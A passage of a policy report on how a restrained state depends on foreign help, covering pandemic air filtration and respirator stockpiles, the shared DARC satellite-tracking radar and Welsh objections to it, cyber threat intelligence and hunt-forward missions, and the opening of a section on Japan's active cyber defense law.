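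Trials with people have given less impressive results. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck of Yale University and his colleagues promoted masks in several hundred villages during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of people who wore one properly rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 11 percent in villages that received surgical masks. In another trial, Mark Loeb of McMaster University and his colleagues gave about 1,000 health workers either N95 respirators or ordinary medical masks. About 9 percent of the respirator group and 10 percent of the mask group caught COVID-19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Health workers could also catch the virus at home or in the break room, where few of them wore a mask or respirator.

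These results show how people behave when a disease is moderately dangerous and masks are a nuisance. They are weak evidence of how people would behave if a disease killed a large share of those it infected, since they would then have a much stronger reason to wear a respirator all day. Workers who run power stations, water systems and food supplies would also need respirators before they agreed to come to work.

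Stockpiles matter because everyone needs respirators at the same time. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. China made about half of the world's masks, and many governments restricted exports.

Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would make a stockpile much easier to build. Suppose a country wants to protect 50 million essential workers for 180 days. If each worker uses one disposable respirator a day, the country needs 9 billion, which cost $4.5 billion at 50 cents each. If each worker gets one reusable respirator, it needs 50 million, which cost $2 billion at $40 each, including spare filters. These prices are only illustrative, and the country would also have to pay for storage, fitting and training. Needing fewer respirators matters more than the savings, because 9 billion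 would be extremely hard to store or make quickly.

Air filters require less effort from people because nobody has to wear them. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the removal rate. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding a portable filter equivalent to four more air changes an hour raises the total from two to six and cuts the concentration to a third. Filtering helps people across the room much more than those sitting face to face with the infected person.

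There is good evidence that filters clean the air. At Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, researchers detected the COVID-19 virus in the air of a ward on all five days they tested before switching on filtering machines, and on none of the five days they tested with the machines running. There is less evidence that filters reduce illness. A CDC study of elementary schools in Georgia found 35 percent fewer COVID-19 cases where schools had improved ventilation, and 48 percent fewer where they had also added filters. But the schools chose what to install, and those that did more to clean the air may also have done more to prevent infection in other ways.

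Two $150 filters for a class of 25 cost only $12 a pupil, plus electricity and replacement filters. The filters also remove smoke and pollen, so a school benefits even if there is never another pandemic.

Ultraviolet light can inactivate germs much faster than filters can remove them. Older germicidal lamps can hurt the eyes and skin, so engineers aim them at the upper part of a room. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometers, that barely penetrates the outer layer of the skin, so they can shine on the whole room while people are in it. British researchers tested such lamps in a room-sized chamber and found that they cut the amount of a test bacterium in the air by 98 percent. That is equivalent to replacing the air 184 times an hour, compared with about 12 times in a typical hospital isolation room.

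It is much less clear how many infections the lamps would prevent. In the best-known success, during a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 percent of susceptible pupils caught the disease in Philadelphia-area classrooms with older ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54 percent in classrooms without them. Later school trials were disappointing, probably because children also infected each other on buses and at home. Far-ultraviolet lamps can also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs, and researchers know little about the effects of years of exposure. The lamps cost much more than a portable filter. It would make sense to test them widely now, but it is too early to rely on them.

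Measures like these can be valuable even if they don't stop a disease. If each patient infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air and respirators halve the number each patient infects, to 1.5, the tenth round has only about 58 new cases. The epidemic is still growing, but the country has much more time to make vaccines and tests.

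### What a country would still need from abroad

If protection at home were good enough, a country would not need to care whether foreign suppliers screen their DNA orders, but no country is close to that yet. Hardly any provide clean air in most of their public buildings, and nobody knows how well clean air would protect against a pathogen designed to do harm. Screening is cheap and intrudes little on anyone, so it would be foolish to give it up in the meantime.

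Protection at home might also reduce the need for early detection, but only if it is always on. An air filter that runs all year protects a classroom before anyone knows there is a new disease. Stockpiled respirators and border closures still depend on a warning, because someone has to decide when to hand out the respirators and no country can keep its border closed permanently. New Zealand acted in time because it could see what was happening elsewhere. Testing sewage and travelers at home can replace part of that warning, but a country that waits for its own first cases has lost the chance to keep the disease out and would have to learn how deadly it is from cases among its own people.

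Spending on protection at home is growing in some places. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million from the government and companies to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). In the United States, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes resilience part of deterrence, on the reasonable idea that an attack is less attractive when it is less likely to succeed. Neighboring countries have little to fear from filters in schools, because nobody can use them as a weapon. A rival with a history of biological weapons might cause more alarm if it suddenly bought respirators for its whole population, because it would have less to lose if a disease it released spread back to it. Sharing the designs or the stockpile could calm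 such fears.

A country's need for foreign supplies is the hardest dependence to remove. It can stockpile respirators and filters years in advance, but it can't stockpile a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet. Developing that vaccine may require samples from another country, and few countries could make enough doses by themselves. New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for most of two years but still had to ask Spain and Denmark for vaccine.

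## Tracking satellites with radars on allied soil

A country cannot track a satellite from its own soil while the satellite is on the far side of the Earth. Governments track satellites to avoid collisions and to notice when another state's satellite approaches one of theirs. This work is called space situational awareness: knowing what is in orbit, where it is and what it is doing. Armed forces also call it space domain awareness.

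The geostationary belt, a ring 35,786 km above the equator, is one of the hardest places to watch. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot on the ground, which suits television, weather forecasting and military communications. In Durham University's SPARC brief *Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability*, James Osborn and Bleddyn Bowen count more than 600 active satellites in the belt. They write that Chinese and Russian satellites have made close passes and risky maneuvers near British and allied ones. Tracking shows that a satellite has come close, but not why. A close pass that may seem merely irresponsible in quiet times could look like the first strike of a war during a crisis.

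Telescopes can follow objects in the belt, but clouds and daylight interfere. Radar works at any hour and in any weather, but its echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. An object 36,000 km away returns about 1.7 million times less energy than the same object at 1,000 km, so a radar for the belt has to be very large and powerful.

### Why one country cannot watch the whole belt

The curve of the Earth sets the limit. When a satellite is exactly on the horizon of a radar on the equator, the radar, the satellite and the center of the Earth form a triangle with a right angle at the radar. The Earth's radius is 6,378 km and the orbit's radius is 42,164 km, so the cosine of the angle at the center is 6,378 ÷ 42,164, or 0.151, and the angle is 81.3 degrees.

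The radar can therefore cover at most 81.3 degrees of longitude in each direction, or 162.6 degrees in total, which is less than half the circle. Two radars at opposite points on the equator would cover 325 degrees and miss 35, so full coverage takes at least three sites, spaced well apart.

The arc is shorter for radars farther from the equator. At latitude *φ*, a radar covers the longitudes within *Δ* degrees of its own, where cos *Δ* = 0.151 ÷ cos *φ*. For Wales, at 52 degrees north, *Δ* is about 76 degrees.

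Radars also work poorly near the horizon, where hills block the beam and it passes through more air. If a radar on the equator must point at least 5 degrees above the horizon, its reach falls from 81.3 to 76.3 degrees each way, and 0.236 (the cosine of 76.3 degrees) replaces 0.151 in the formula. At a minimum of 10 degrees, the reach is 71.4 degrees and the cosine is 0.318.

The United States, Britain and Australia have chosen three sites for a shared radar network. The formula gives the part of the belt that each could cover:

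| Site | Down to the horizon | At least 5 degrees up | At least 10 degrees up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exmouth, Western Australia | 34°E to 165°W | 39°E to 171°W | 44°E to 176°W |
| Cawdor Barracks, Wales | 81°W to 71°E | 73°W to 62°E | 64°W to 54°E |
| Lake Kickapoo, Texas | 178°W to 19°W | 172°W to 25°W | 166°W to 31°W |

If the radars can track satellites down to 5 degrees above the horizon, their three arcs just cover the belt, with the Texas and Australian arcs overlapping by less than 2 degrees over the Pacific. If the minimum is 10 degrees, those two arcs leave a gap of almost 10 degrees. The partners promise overlapping coverage, so they must expect the radars to work at low angles.

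Even the United States, which has islands on both sides of the world, couldn't get full radar coverage from its own territory alone. Radars in Guam and the US Virgin Islands would still leave a gap of nearly 50 degrees over Africa and the Middle East.

A country needs radars abroad for geometric reasons only if it wants to watch the whole geostationary belt. A satellite that serves a country directly has to be above that country's horizon, so a radar at home can track it and anything near it. The home radar would usually also give some warning of an approaching satellite. A satellite 100 km below the belt circles slightly faster than those in it and gains about 1.3 degrees a day on them. At that rate, it would take more than seven weeks to travel from the edge of the Welsh radar's view to a satellite due south of Wales. A satellite 1,000 km below the belt would take about five days.

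This warning does not help against an attacker already parked nearby or one who jams the satellite from the ground. But a state that serves no distant forces or customers has much less need to see the far side of the belt. Britain wants a wider view partly because its armed forces operate around the world.

### The three sites and their hosts

The three countries signed a 22-year agreement in September 2023 to build the Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability, or DARC. Sodders explains in *Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability makes tremendous progress in first year* that the system combines the signals of many smaller dishes instead of relying on one gigantic dish. The Welsh design has six dishes to transmit and 21 to receive, each about 15 meters across. In August 2025, engineers at Exmouth used seven dishes together as a single radar to track several satellites.

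American forces began using the Exmouth radar in September 2025, before testing was complete. A year later, the U.S. Space Force chose Lake Kickapoo as its preferred third site, and it plans to start construction there in 2027. The British site still lacks planning permission.

In 2023 the partners expected all three radars to be working by the end of the decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deep-Space Radar on Track Despite Early Construction Delays, Space Force Says* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, now expects them to be working by December 2032 and found unexpected cost growth. The Space Force blamed the early delays partly on the time it took to finalize the agreement with the host country. It disputes that those delays will hold up the third site, which it had considered canceling in 2025.

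In return for hosting one radar site, Britain would receive data from all three in the program while paying a small share of the cost. The Ministry of Defence's *Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC) Environmental Statement* (2026) puts the whole program at £6.4 billion, most of it American money. The ministry estimates that a purely British network would cost four times as much as joining this one and would take years, if not decades, to develop. Britain would also have to lease land overseas for its own network, which would require more reach abroad than sharing one.

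The agreement promises Britain "equal priority" with its partners. The dishes observe one part of the sky at a time, and in a crisis each country may want them pointed somewhere different. A US squadron in Florida currently operates the Australian radar, and Tanter (2025), in *Deep-Space Advanced Radar Capability [DARC]*, writes that data from all the sites will go to an American-led operations center in California. Britain and Australia will have to trust the Americans to keep the promise even when their own need for the radars is greatest.

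Australia gets the same network, and its government will reportedly spend almost $2 billion over more than 20 years to operate and maintain the site. *Deep-Space Advanced Radar Capability, Site 1, Exmouth* (Tanter, 2025) found that as of August 2025 nobody had released details of what Australian forces would do there. The peninsula already had several other military installations, including an American-built telescope for tracking satellites.

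### Opposition in Wales

The Welsh government could stop the British radar by refusing it planning permission. The UK government is responsible for defense, but *WQ93115* (2024), a written answer in the Welsh parliament (Senedd), confirms that military projects need planning permission like any other. Welsh ministers can make such decisions in place of the local council.

Welsh ministers took over the decision on the DARC radar in July 2026, about a week before the council's planning committee was due to vote on it. In a letter quoted in *Welsh ministers seize DARC radar decision days before council vote* (Peters, 2026), they cited national security and possible conflicts with landscape and wildlife policy but took no position on the radar itself. Plaid Cymru, the nationalist party that now leads the Welsh government, had voted in 2024 to oppose the project. The council had received 1,121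 objections and one message of support, and almost 20,000 people had signed a petition against the dishes, which would stand near a national park.

Residents worry about the view, and some also fear that the radar would make the area a military target. The fear has some basis, because the network has no spare site, which gives an enemy a reason to attack each one. If an enemy destroyed the Welsh site, the other two would leave a gap in coverage from about 25°W to 39°E, over much of Europe and Africa.

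In April 2026 Eluned Morgan, then Wales's first minister, questioned whether the United States was still a reliable partner and asked for a pause while Donald Trump remains president, according to Swansea Bay News' *Planning application lodged for 27 giant radar dishes at Brawdy* (2026). That pause would cover only a small part of a 22-year agreement, and Britain has no say in who governs the United States for the rest of it.

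Supporters expect the radar to bring jobs. In 2024 the British government spoke of up to 100 people at the base, but its planning documents now forecast 60 full-time jobs. Campaigners told Nation.Cymru, in *Wales vs Westminster showdown as campaigners request 'call in'*, that most of the jobs would go to Americans and that the area would lose hundreds of jobs overall because the present staff would have to leave. That comparison wrongly blames the radar for the departures, because the ministry announced in 2016 that it would close the barracks, no earlier than 2028.

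The two sides also disagree about who should speak for the area. Nation.Cymru's *Labour MP criticises Welsh Government for calling in controversial radar plans* (2026) reports that Henry Tufnell, the local Labour member of the British parliament, accused Welsh ministers of denying residents a say. Residents got another chance to comment in November, and campaigners urged councillors to formally oppose the scheme, according to Sinclair's *Councillors urged to oppose controversial space radar plans amid public backlash* (2026).

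The British government owns the land and has agreed to the radar, so the United States has this reach by consent. That consent is freer than in many of the virus-sample deals, since no British patient would lose treatment if Wales refused. Geography did not require a site in Wales, and one in southern Spain would cover more of the belt. The ministry says Britain is the only country in that part of the world with secure enough communications for the job, and Britain already shares intelligence closely with the United States.

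The ministry rejected a site at West Freugh, in Scotland, partly because it was too far north to cover enough of the belt. By the formula above, West Freugh would cover only about 3 degrees of arc less than Cawdor Barracks, so the ministry must have set a stricter requirement or counted obstacles not included in the formula.

### How the radar could help an attacker

Britain and the United States describe the radar differently. The Ministry of Defence's *Planning Statement* for Welsh planners describes the radar's purpose and technology as "only to monitor and report actions". In May 2026, the U.S. Space Force release *New deep space radar capability employed early* described it as enabling "multiple space control kill chains". Space control includes action against an enemy's satellites, and a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another Space Force copy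 of the release has "concepts" instead of "kill chains".

General Douglas Schiess, who now heads the Space Force, told Congress in written testimony that the possible actions include strikes from the ground, strikes from orbit and interference with a satellite's communications. The dishes can't do any of these things, but campaigners who call the radar part of a weapons system are closer to the Space Force's account than the British ministry is.

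Jervis classed systems that warn of an attack as defensive, but a tracking radar doesn't fit that category well. An operator needs to know exactly where a satellite and a piece of debris will be to avoid a collision, and an attacker needs to know exactly where the satellite will be to hit it. A rival may detect the radar's beam on its own satellite, but it can't tell from the beam which purpose the tracking serves, because the beam is the same for both.

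The rival has to judge from other evidence, such as whether the radar's owner has weapons that could use the data and what the owner has said publicly. Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon, a senior Space Force commander, visited Australia in May 2026 and said that purely defensive strategies were "no longer viable". He called space domain awareness one of Australia's most vital contributions, and discussed linking sensors in Australia to a new American military network in low orbit. China or Russia would be sensible to assume that the radar would help American forces attack their satellites in a war. That doesn't show that the United States intends to strike first. Schiess says China and Russia have already fielded weapons that threaten American satellites.

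Each side's preparations can therefore alarm the other, which is the security dilemma again. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that leaders worsen it by assuming attack has a large advantage over defense in space. He thinks the balance is nearly neutral and will shift toward defense as states spread their services over more satellites, because losing one will then matter less. He also worries that armed forces have a near-monopoly on information about what happens in orbit, so outsiders cannot challenge exaggerated claims about threats.

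Publishing tracking data would help with that problem by letting other countries check an accusation that a satellite had made a threatening approach. Osborn and Bowen recommend that Britain share suitable data internationally. The published data could still do harm, since an attacker could read them too.

The radar in Australia only collects observations, and using it has given the United States no control over Australian territory. But the uses of the data could expand, and a host that agreed to help prevent collisions may find that its agreement also covers helping to find targets.

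### What a smaller country could use

A country could avoid needing a host by putting its sensors in orbit. No state owns the geostationary belt, so a country doesn't need permission to fly there. The United States already has inspection satellites near it, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dynamic Space Operations* notes that they carry limited fuel and that rivals can easily track them. They may also cause more alarm than a radar, because a satellite that comes close enough to inspect another may be close enough to damage it. When an inspection satellite is on the far side of the Earth, its owner needs a relay or a foreign ground station to communicate with it.

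Commercial tracking data are easier to get. The British ministry rejected them as unreliable and no better than data from its existing sensors, because the companies rely on telescopes and on listening for satellites' radio signals. Listening can't detect debris or a satellite that isn't transmitting. Osborn and Bowen are more positive about telescopes, describing them as precise, relatively affordable and easy to add in numbers. Both sides have a stake in the question, since the ministry was making the case for its radar and the Durham center builds telescope instruments. The ministry's objections are strong for a country that needs to act within minutes, but a country that mainly wants to know whether something has been drifting toward its satellite for a week can usually wait for a night clear enough for telescopes.

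Shared catalogs cost the least. The United States has long published the orbits of most objects it tracks, but withholds those of many of its own military satellites. European Union members also pool their sensors to provide collision warnings. A small country could use these services without hosting any equipment, but it would depend on the owners to keep publishing honestly in a crisis.

A neutral country would probably do best to combine free catalogs for collision warnings, a few telescopes at home to watch the satellites it relies on, and data from companies in more than one country as a check. Tokugawa officials similarly checked Dutch reports against those brought by Chinese junks. The country would learn less, and later, than a member of the radar network, but it would avoid supplying targeting data to one side, a role hard to reconcile with neutrality.

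Ground-based transmitters that provide time and position would protect Britain against the loss of GPS better than the radar would. They require no tracking, and they would work whether GPS was lost to a collision, an attack or a fault in the satellites. The British ministry argues for the radar by warning that losing GPS for a day would cost Britain about £1.42 billion. But GPS satellites orbit far below the geostationary belt, and Osborn and Bowen point out that the radar will not track objects at their height.

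## Learning about attackers inside other countries' networks

A radar on friendly soil can track a foreign satellite, but nobody can examine a hacking group's software from a distance. The software is on the attackers' computers and, once they have used it, on their victims' computers. A country can study it after an attack at home. To learn about it earlier, the country has to look inside other people's networks or hear from someone who has.

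### What defenders want to know

Threat intelligence is information defenders can use about attackers' tools, infrastructure, methods and targets. The infrastructure is mostly servers that attackers use to control the machines they have broken into. A hospital that knows those servers' addresses can block all traffic to and from them. This often makes a malicious program already on the hospital's computers useless, because the attackers can no longer send it commands or receive stolen files.

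A copy of the program gives defenders features to search for, such as a distinctive piece of code. Hospital staff can also check old records for the same clues. If one of their computers contacted a known attack server last March, an intruder may have been inside ever since. Defenders who know whom the attackers plan to target and how they usually get in can decide what to guard first. If the attackers have found a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about, warning the maker can lead to a repair that protects every customer.

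Much of this knowledge soon goes out of date, since attackers can rent new servers and alter their code. AI also leaves defenders less time to use what they learn. Major General Mike Fayers, who commands the British military's cyber force, said defenders once had a few days to fix a flaw but now have "double-digit minutes" to respond (Woollacott, 2026, *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals*). With so little time, a warning is useful only if software can act on it automatically.

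### The NSA and BYZANTINE CANDOR

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also helps protect American government networks. In the 2000s it tracked a large set of Chinese intrusions under the code name BYZANTINE HADES. According to documents later leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, the agency's defenders asked its own hackers for help with one of the groups responsible, which it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. The hackers got into five computers from which the group launched its operations.

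The political scientist Ben Buchanan writes in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that they learned whom the group planned to attack next, because the computers held biographies of senior White House officials and of employees of the government and its defense contractors. They also obtained the source code of the group's tools, including new ones, and information about the software flaws it was exploiting.

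This uninvited observation abroad meant that the NSA could warn people before the group reached them, whereas defenders who study a victim's network learn only what the attackers have already done. Another leaked document describes how the agency's defenders saw a BYZANTINE HADES attack coming against four top American military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and stopped it. Buchanan doesn't attribute that success to the five computers, and the evidence is the agency's own account of its work.

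According to the leaked documents, the NSA could act abroad as well as observe, using this kind of intelligence to send malicious code back toward attackers.

### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

Buchanan argues that intrusions like this one can make both countries less safe, even if neither wants a conflict. His argument has three steps.

An attacker who wants to do precise damage has to prepare inside the target's network, often long in advance. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017), a book review, retells an example from the book it reviews. American hackers got into Iran's air defense, transport and financial systems in case the Obama administration's diplomatic effort to limit Iran's nuclear program failed.

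Defenders have their own reasons to break into foreign networks, as the NSA did. So a government that finds foreign hackers in an important network can't tell whether they came to prepare an attack or to prevent one, and even those who came to prevent one could later decide to attack. Buchanan points out that the attacks that erased computers at Sony and the oil company Saudi Aramco required no more access than a defensive intrusion does. The government therefore has reason to assume the worst and break into more of the other side's networks, which alarms the other side. This is Jervis's most dangerous case, in which attack seems to have the advantage and looks just like defense.

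Governments sometimes misread intrusions. In 1998 American officials feared that Saddam Hussein was behind a break-in at military networks and was preparing a crippling attack, but the hackers were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* that Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure indicated preparation for a possible war. She may well be right. But a Chinese official who found American hackers in a government computer could likewise conclude that the United States was preparing for war, and in the case of BYZANTINE CANDOR that might have been wrong.

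One objection is that all governments spy and know that others do, so a discovered intrusion should cause little more than an angry statement. Buchanan accepts that a defensive intrusion is far less provocative than stationing troops in a rival's territory, but argues that hackers can turn from spying to sabotage very quickly, and that governments may not tolerate espionage that makes an attack on them easier. His argument is convincing for a power grid, where an intruder can learn little besides how to shut it down, but weaker for a hacking group's own computers, since losing those would not endanger the public.

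Another objection is that only the most capable states could do what the NSA did. Buchanan replies that other states may have more need to do it. The United States can collect a great deal passively, by reading traffic on the internet's main routes with the help of large telecommunications companies. Canada has more than 200 sensors around the world for a similar purpose. A country without such access has fewer ways to learn about attackers without breaking into networks. This should worry a small restrained state, though Buchanan leaves out what the state could get from others.

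Reviewers raised further doubts in Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable 10-6*. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of technology and security, disputed the common belief that attackers have a general advantage in cyberspace. Most successful intrusions use known flaws that the victim could in principle have repaired. She added that officials who speak of the attacker's advantage are often asking for more money and authority. Buchanan answered that he didn't claim a general advantage, and that the dilemma arises as long as policymakers believe in one. He is right about how the dilemma starts, but Slayton's point matters more to a country deciding what to do, because a country that has left known flaws open hasn't yet shown that it needs to break into other countries' networks.

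Jon Lindsay, another reviewer, thought constant spying might even keep the peace. A government that uses its access to do damage usually reveals the access and loses it, so it has a reason to keep watching instead. Each side also learns what the other cares about.

### What research says about escalation

Later research has mostly supported Lindsay. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) used simulations and surveys to study how people respond to international crises, and concluded that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond without using military force. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Jensen and Valeriano also examined cyber actions between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Few of the attacks were meant to cause decisive damage, and attacks did not tend to set off further attacks.

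RUSI, a British defense think tank, notes that no state has yet answered a cyberattack with conventional force. The closest case was in 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire.

This record is reassuring about ordinary times, but it doesn't really test the case Buchanan fears most. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) notes that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear powers. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham studied how Chinese and American leaders think about such operations and concluded that the risk of accidental escalation in a future crisis "cannot be dismissed". Healey and Jervis (2020) found good arguments on both sides, and warned that states were coming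 closer to causing deaths and major destruction by cyberattack outside wartime.

Most of these studies are about whether cyber operations lead to war. The dilemma can do harm without a war if countries respond to intrusions with more of their own, making everyone's networks less secure. A restrained state that breaks into a rival's computers is therefore unlikely to start a war, but it would add to the kind of activity it wants to be safe from. It would also have little control over when the rival finds out, and the worst time would be during a crisis.

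### Hunting at a partner's invitation

In a hunt forward operation, a country invites a partner country's cyber team to search its networks for intruders. US Cyber Command, the part of the American military that defends and attacks computer networks, has run these operations since 2018. The teams search victims' computers rather than the attackers' own, but they can still give the United States early warning because attackers often try out their methods in other countries first.

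Cyber Command ran about five hunt forward missions in 2018, according to MeriTalk's *CYBERCOM Working 25 Hunt Forward Missions This Year*. By 2025 it was running more than two dozen a year, according to *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). SecurityWeek reported a total of 55 missions in 27 countries as of late 2023. Rudd, who heads the command, has since put the total at more than 100 deployments to over 30 countries. Most missions after late 2023 were therefore probably return visits, which may mean that hosts found the earlier ones worthwhile.

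Skilled visitors search the host's networks and show it what to remove. They take home copies of malicious programs and knowledge of how the attackers work. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First 'Hunt Forward' Operation in Latin America* explains that the visitors share what they learn with the host, American security agencies and private companies. Cyber Command also publishes some of it. After the 2023 missions, it released more than 90 samples of malicious software, which defenders anywhere could use.

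The best-known mission took place in Ukraine shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. George Dubynski, a Ukrainian deputy minister, went to Washington in late 2021 to ask for help. The Record's *Ukraine says joint mission with US derailed Moscow's cyberattacks* reports that the two governments agreed in 30 days on which networks the team could search and how, a process that typically takes months. About 40 American operators then flew to Kyiv and worked in pairs with Ukrainian specialists.

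A few weeks into the hunt, the team found a program that demanded a ransom for the victim's files but was designed to destroy them and had no way of restoring them. Dubynski recalled finding about 90 samples of malicious software in important Ukrainian networks. The team was still in Kyiv when Russia began destructive cyberattacks in mid-January, and it passed what it learned to American agencies and companies, according to *Before the Invasion* (2022), by the Cyber National Mission Force, which ran the mission.

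Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said that the joint mission derailed many Russian attacks. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, called the American presence "a contributing factor" but said it was certainly not the key reason for Russia's poor results (C4ISRNET's *Advance work in Ukraine blunted Russian cyber advantage, US says*, 2022). Ukraine had also spent years strengthening its networks, and Russia may have held back from some attacks because it expected to be running the country soon. The mission found dangerous software, but nobody can say how much damage that software would have done.

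Guatemala's case is less dramatic but closer to the position of most small states. Chinese hackers were inside the foreign ministry's systems from September 2022 until February 2025, when a review by the US military's Southern Command led to their discovery. Diálogo's *Guatemala, US Thwart China Spy Threat* reports similar discoveries in Costa Rica and Paraguay. Southern Command publishes Diálogo, so the magazine has an interest in presenting such reviews favorably, but Guatemala's president and foreign ministry confirmed the intrusion.

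Inviting a team also carries risks, because its members see the host's weaknesses as well as the attackers' tools, and they work for a military that itself breaks into foreign networks. A host can limit these risks by choosing which networks to open, having its own staff sit beside the visitors, and recording everything they do. Cyber Command says it doesn't disclose a mission without the partner's consent, which makes it easier for a government to ask for help but harder for its citizens to find out that it did.

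### Using what the hunters find to plan attacks

Cyber Command's unit describes hunt forward missions as "purely defensive". Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy head of the British command responsible for cyber operations, was franker in 2023. He said in The Record's *British Army general says UK now conducting 'hunt forward' operations* that helping partners secure their networks "starts to blur the boundaries between offense and defense". British teams have since gone to countries in Europe and Asia. Fayers said they go only with the host's agreement.

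In RUSI's *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning* (2026), Tacita McCoy-Parkhill proposes that Britain deliberately use its defensive hunts also as reconnaissance for attacks on the intruders. The hunting teams would include people who look for opportunities to attack. They could prepare plans during the mission but would need approval before acting on them.

McCoy-Parkhill recognizes that when a government invites a team to find intruders, it hasn't agreed to help with an attack. She wants Britain to negotiate a consent framework with its partners. It would cover whether Britain may use data from the hunt to plan attacks, whether it may go through computers in the host country to reach a target, and when it must tell the host.

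Negotiating these terms in advance is much better than leaving them vague, but a host could enforce some of them more easily than others. It can check its own records for attacks launched from its network, but it has no way to check how British planners use malicious software once they have taken a copy home. If an attack begins in the host's network, the target may retaliate against the host, whether or not the host knew about the attack.

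The proposal's benefits might also be too small to justify the loss of trust. McCoy-Parkhill notes that the servers a team identifies may belong to third parties whose machines the attackers have taken over. The hunts also depend on governments opening sensitive systems to foreigners. If potential hosts come to see the teams as scouts for an attack, some will stop inviting them, and Britain will lose defensive information too. It is safer for a restrained state to use what it finds only to protect networks, and to write that limit into the agreement.

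The number of hunting missions has grown, but the evidence doesn't show that hunting made attacks necessary. American and British officials already wanted to do more hunting and carry out more attacks. Sutton told Congress that a purely defensive posture "is no longer sufficient", but she based her argument on the threat from China and others, not on anything the hunting teams had found.

### What a small state can get from others

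A small state has good reason not to copy the NSA. It would need skilled hackers, who are scarce even in Britain, and it would risk angering a much stronger country. It might also learn nothing about attackers who don't work for a government. Spying on foreign intelligence services would have given no warning of the attack in October 2016, for example, when hijacked cameras and video recorders flooded an internet firm with traffic and disrupted thousands of companies. It was the largest attack of its kind at the time, and the journalist Brian Krebs traced the software behind it to a fight over customers who played the video game Minecraft.

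Much of the information a small state needs is free. In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, which any government can read. Companies often know more than governments because their products run on many computers. Copinger-Symes said that the threat data the British military collects are "tiny" compared with what Microsoft gathers every day. The Slovak company ESET discovered one of the destructive programs that Russia used against Ukraine, as CyberScoop reported, and other firms helped analyze it. AI companies now also see some attackers at work. In many industries, firms run joint centers that pass warnings among their members.

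The great weakness of shared warnings is that somebody usually has to be attacked first. Suppose attackers use the same tool against 20 countries, one a week in random order. If the first victim discovers the attack and its warning reaches the others within three days, the other 19 get it in time. If that takes six and a half weeks, seven countries have already been attacked and only 13 benefit.

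Both delays are realistic. Russia used a destructive program called WhisperGate against Ukraine in mid-January 2022. Microsoft described it publicly within days, but the first joint American government advisory came on February 26, according to a later advisory by the FBI, CISA and NSA. If attackers use AI to strike all 20 countries in one afternoon, even a warning as fast as Microsoft's will come too late, and the countries will have to rely on the protections they already have at home.

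Sharing also works poorly when attackers single out one country. China, for example, has a special interest in Guatemala because Guatemala recognizes Taiwan. If hackers write a tool for a single ministry, no other victim can warn it. This is the best argument for inviting experienced foreign teams to hunt for intruders, since they can recognize suspicious behavior even if they have never seen the program before. A small state can invite allies other than the United States, which helps if it worries about one ally's motives. Canadian forces, for example, have worked with Latvia's cybersecurity team for years.

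A state that refuses to break into foreign networks may still benefit when its allies do. Rudd says one of Cyber Command's main sources is Section 702, a law that lets the US government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Some of the warnings that reach small states probably begin with such surveillance, or with break-ins like the one against BYZANTINE CANDOR. A state that holds back out of prudence can easily accept these warnings, but one that objects to the surveillance on principle will find it harder, because it usually can't tell where a warning came from.

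Warnings are also useful only if someone acts on them. In December 2021 Microsoft published an account of a hacking group, with technical clues for finding it, and listed Guatemala among the countries where the group had attacked organizations. Nine months later the group got into Guatemala's foreign ministry. It may have changed its tools by then, but a few trained people at the ministry, with time to look, might have found it long before the Americans did.

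## Japan's law on disabling attack servers abroad

In May 2025 Japan's parliament, the Diet, allowed the police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, to enter and disable foreign computers that attackers are using. This is a form of active cyber defense, which goes beyond guarding one's own systems. Japanese officers may delete what they find on the machines, whereas the American hackers who broke into Chinese computers to learn about coming attacks could leave those computers running. The officers don't need permission from the machine's owner or the country where it is located, so this counts as uninvited action abroad on the scale of reach.

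Few states had restricted themselves as tightly as Japan. Article 9 of its 1947 constitution renounces war, and the threat or use of force as a way of settling international disputes. Article 21 protects the secrecy of communications, which limits what the government may learn about traffic even on Japanese networks. *Japan's 2026 Intelligence Reform* (2026), from JIIA, a foreign policy institute in Tokyo, adds that memories of wartime repression left a deep dislike of strong intelligence agencies. Japan could act on that dislike partly because it relied on the United States for much of its intelligence.

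### What pushed Japan to change

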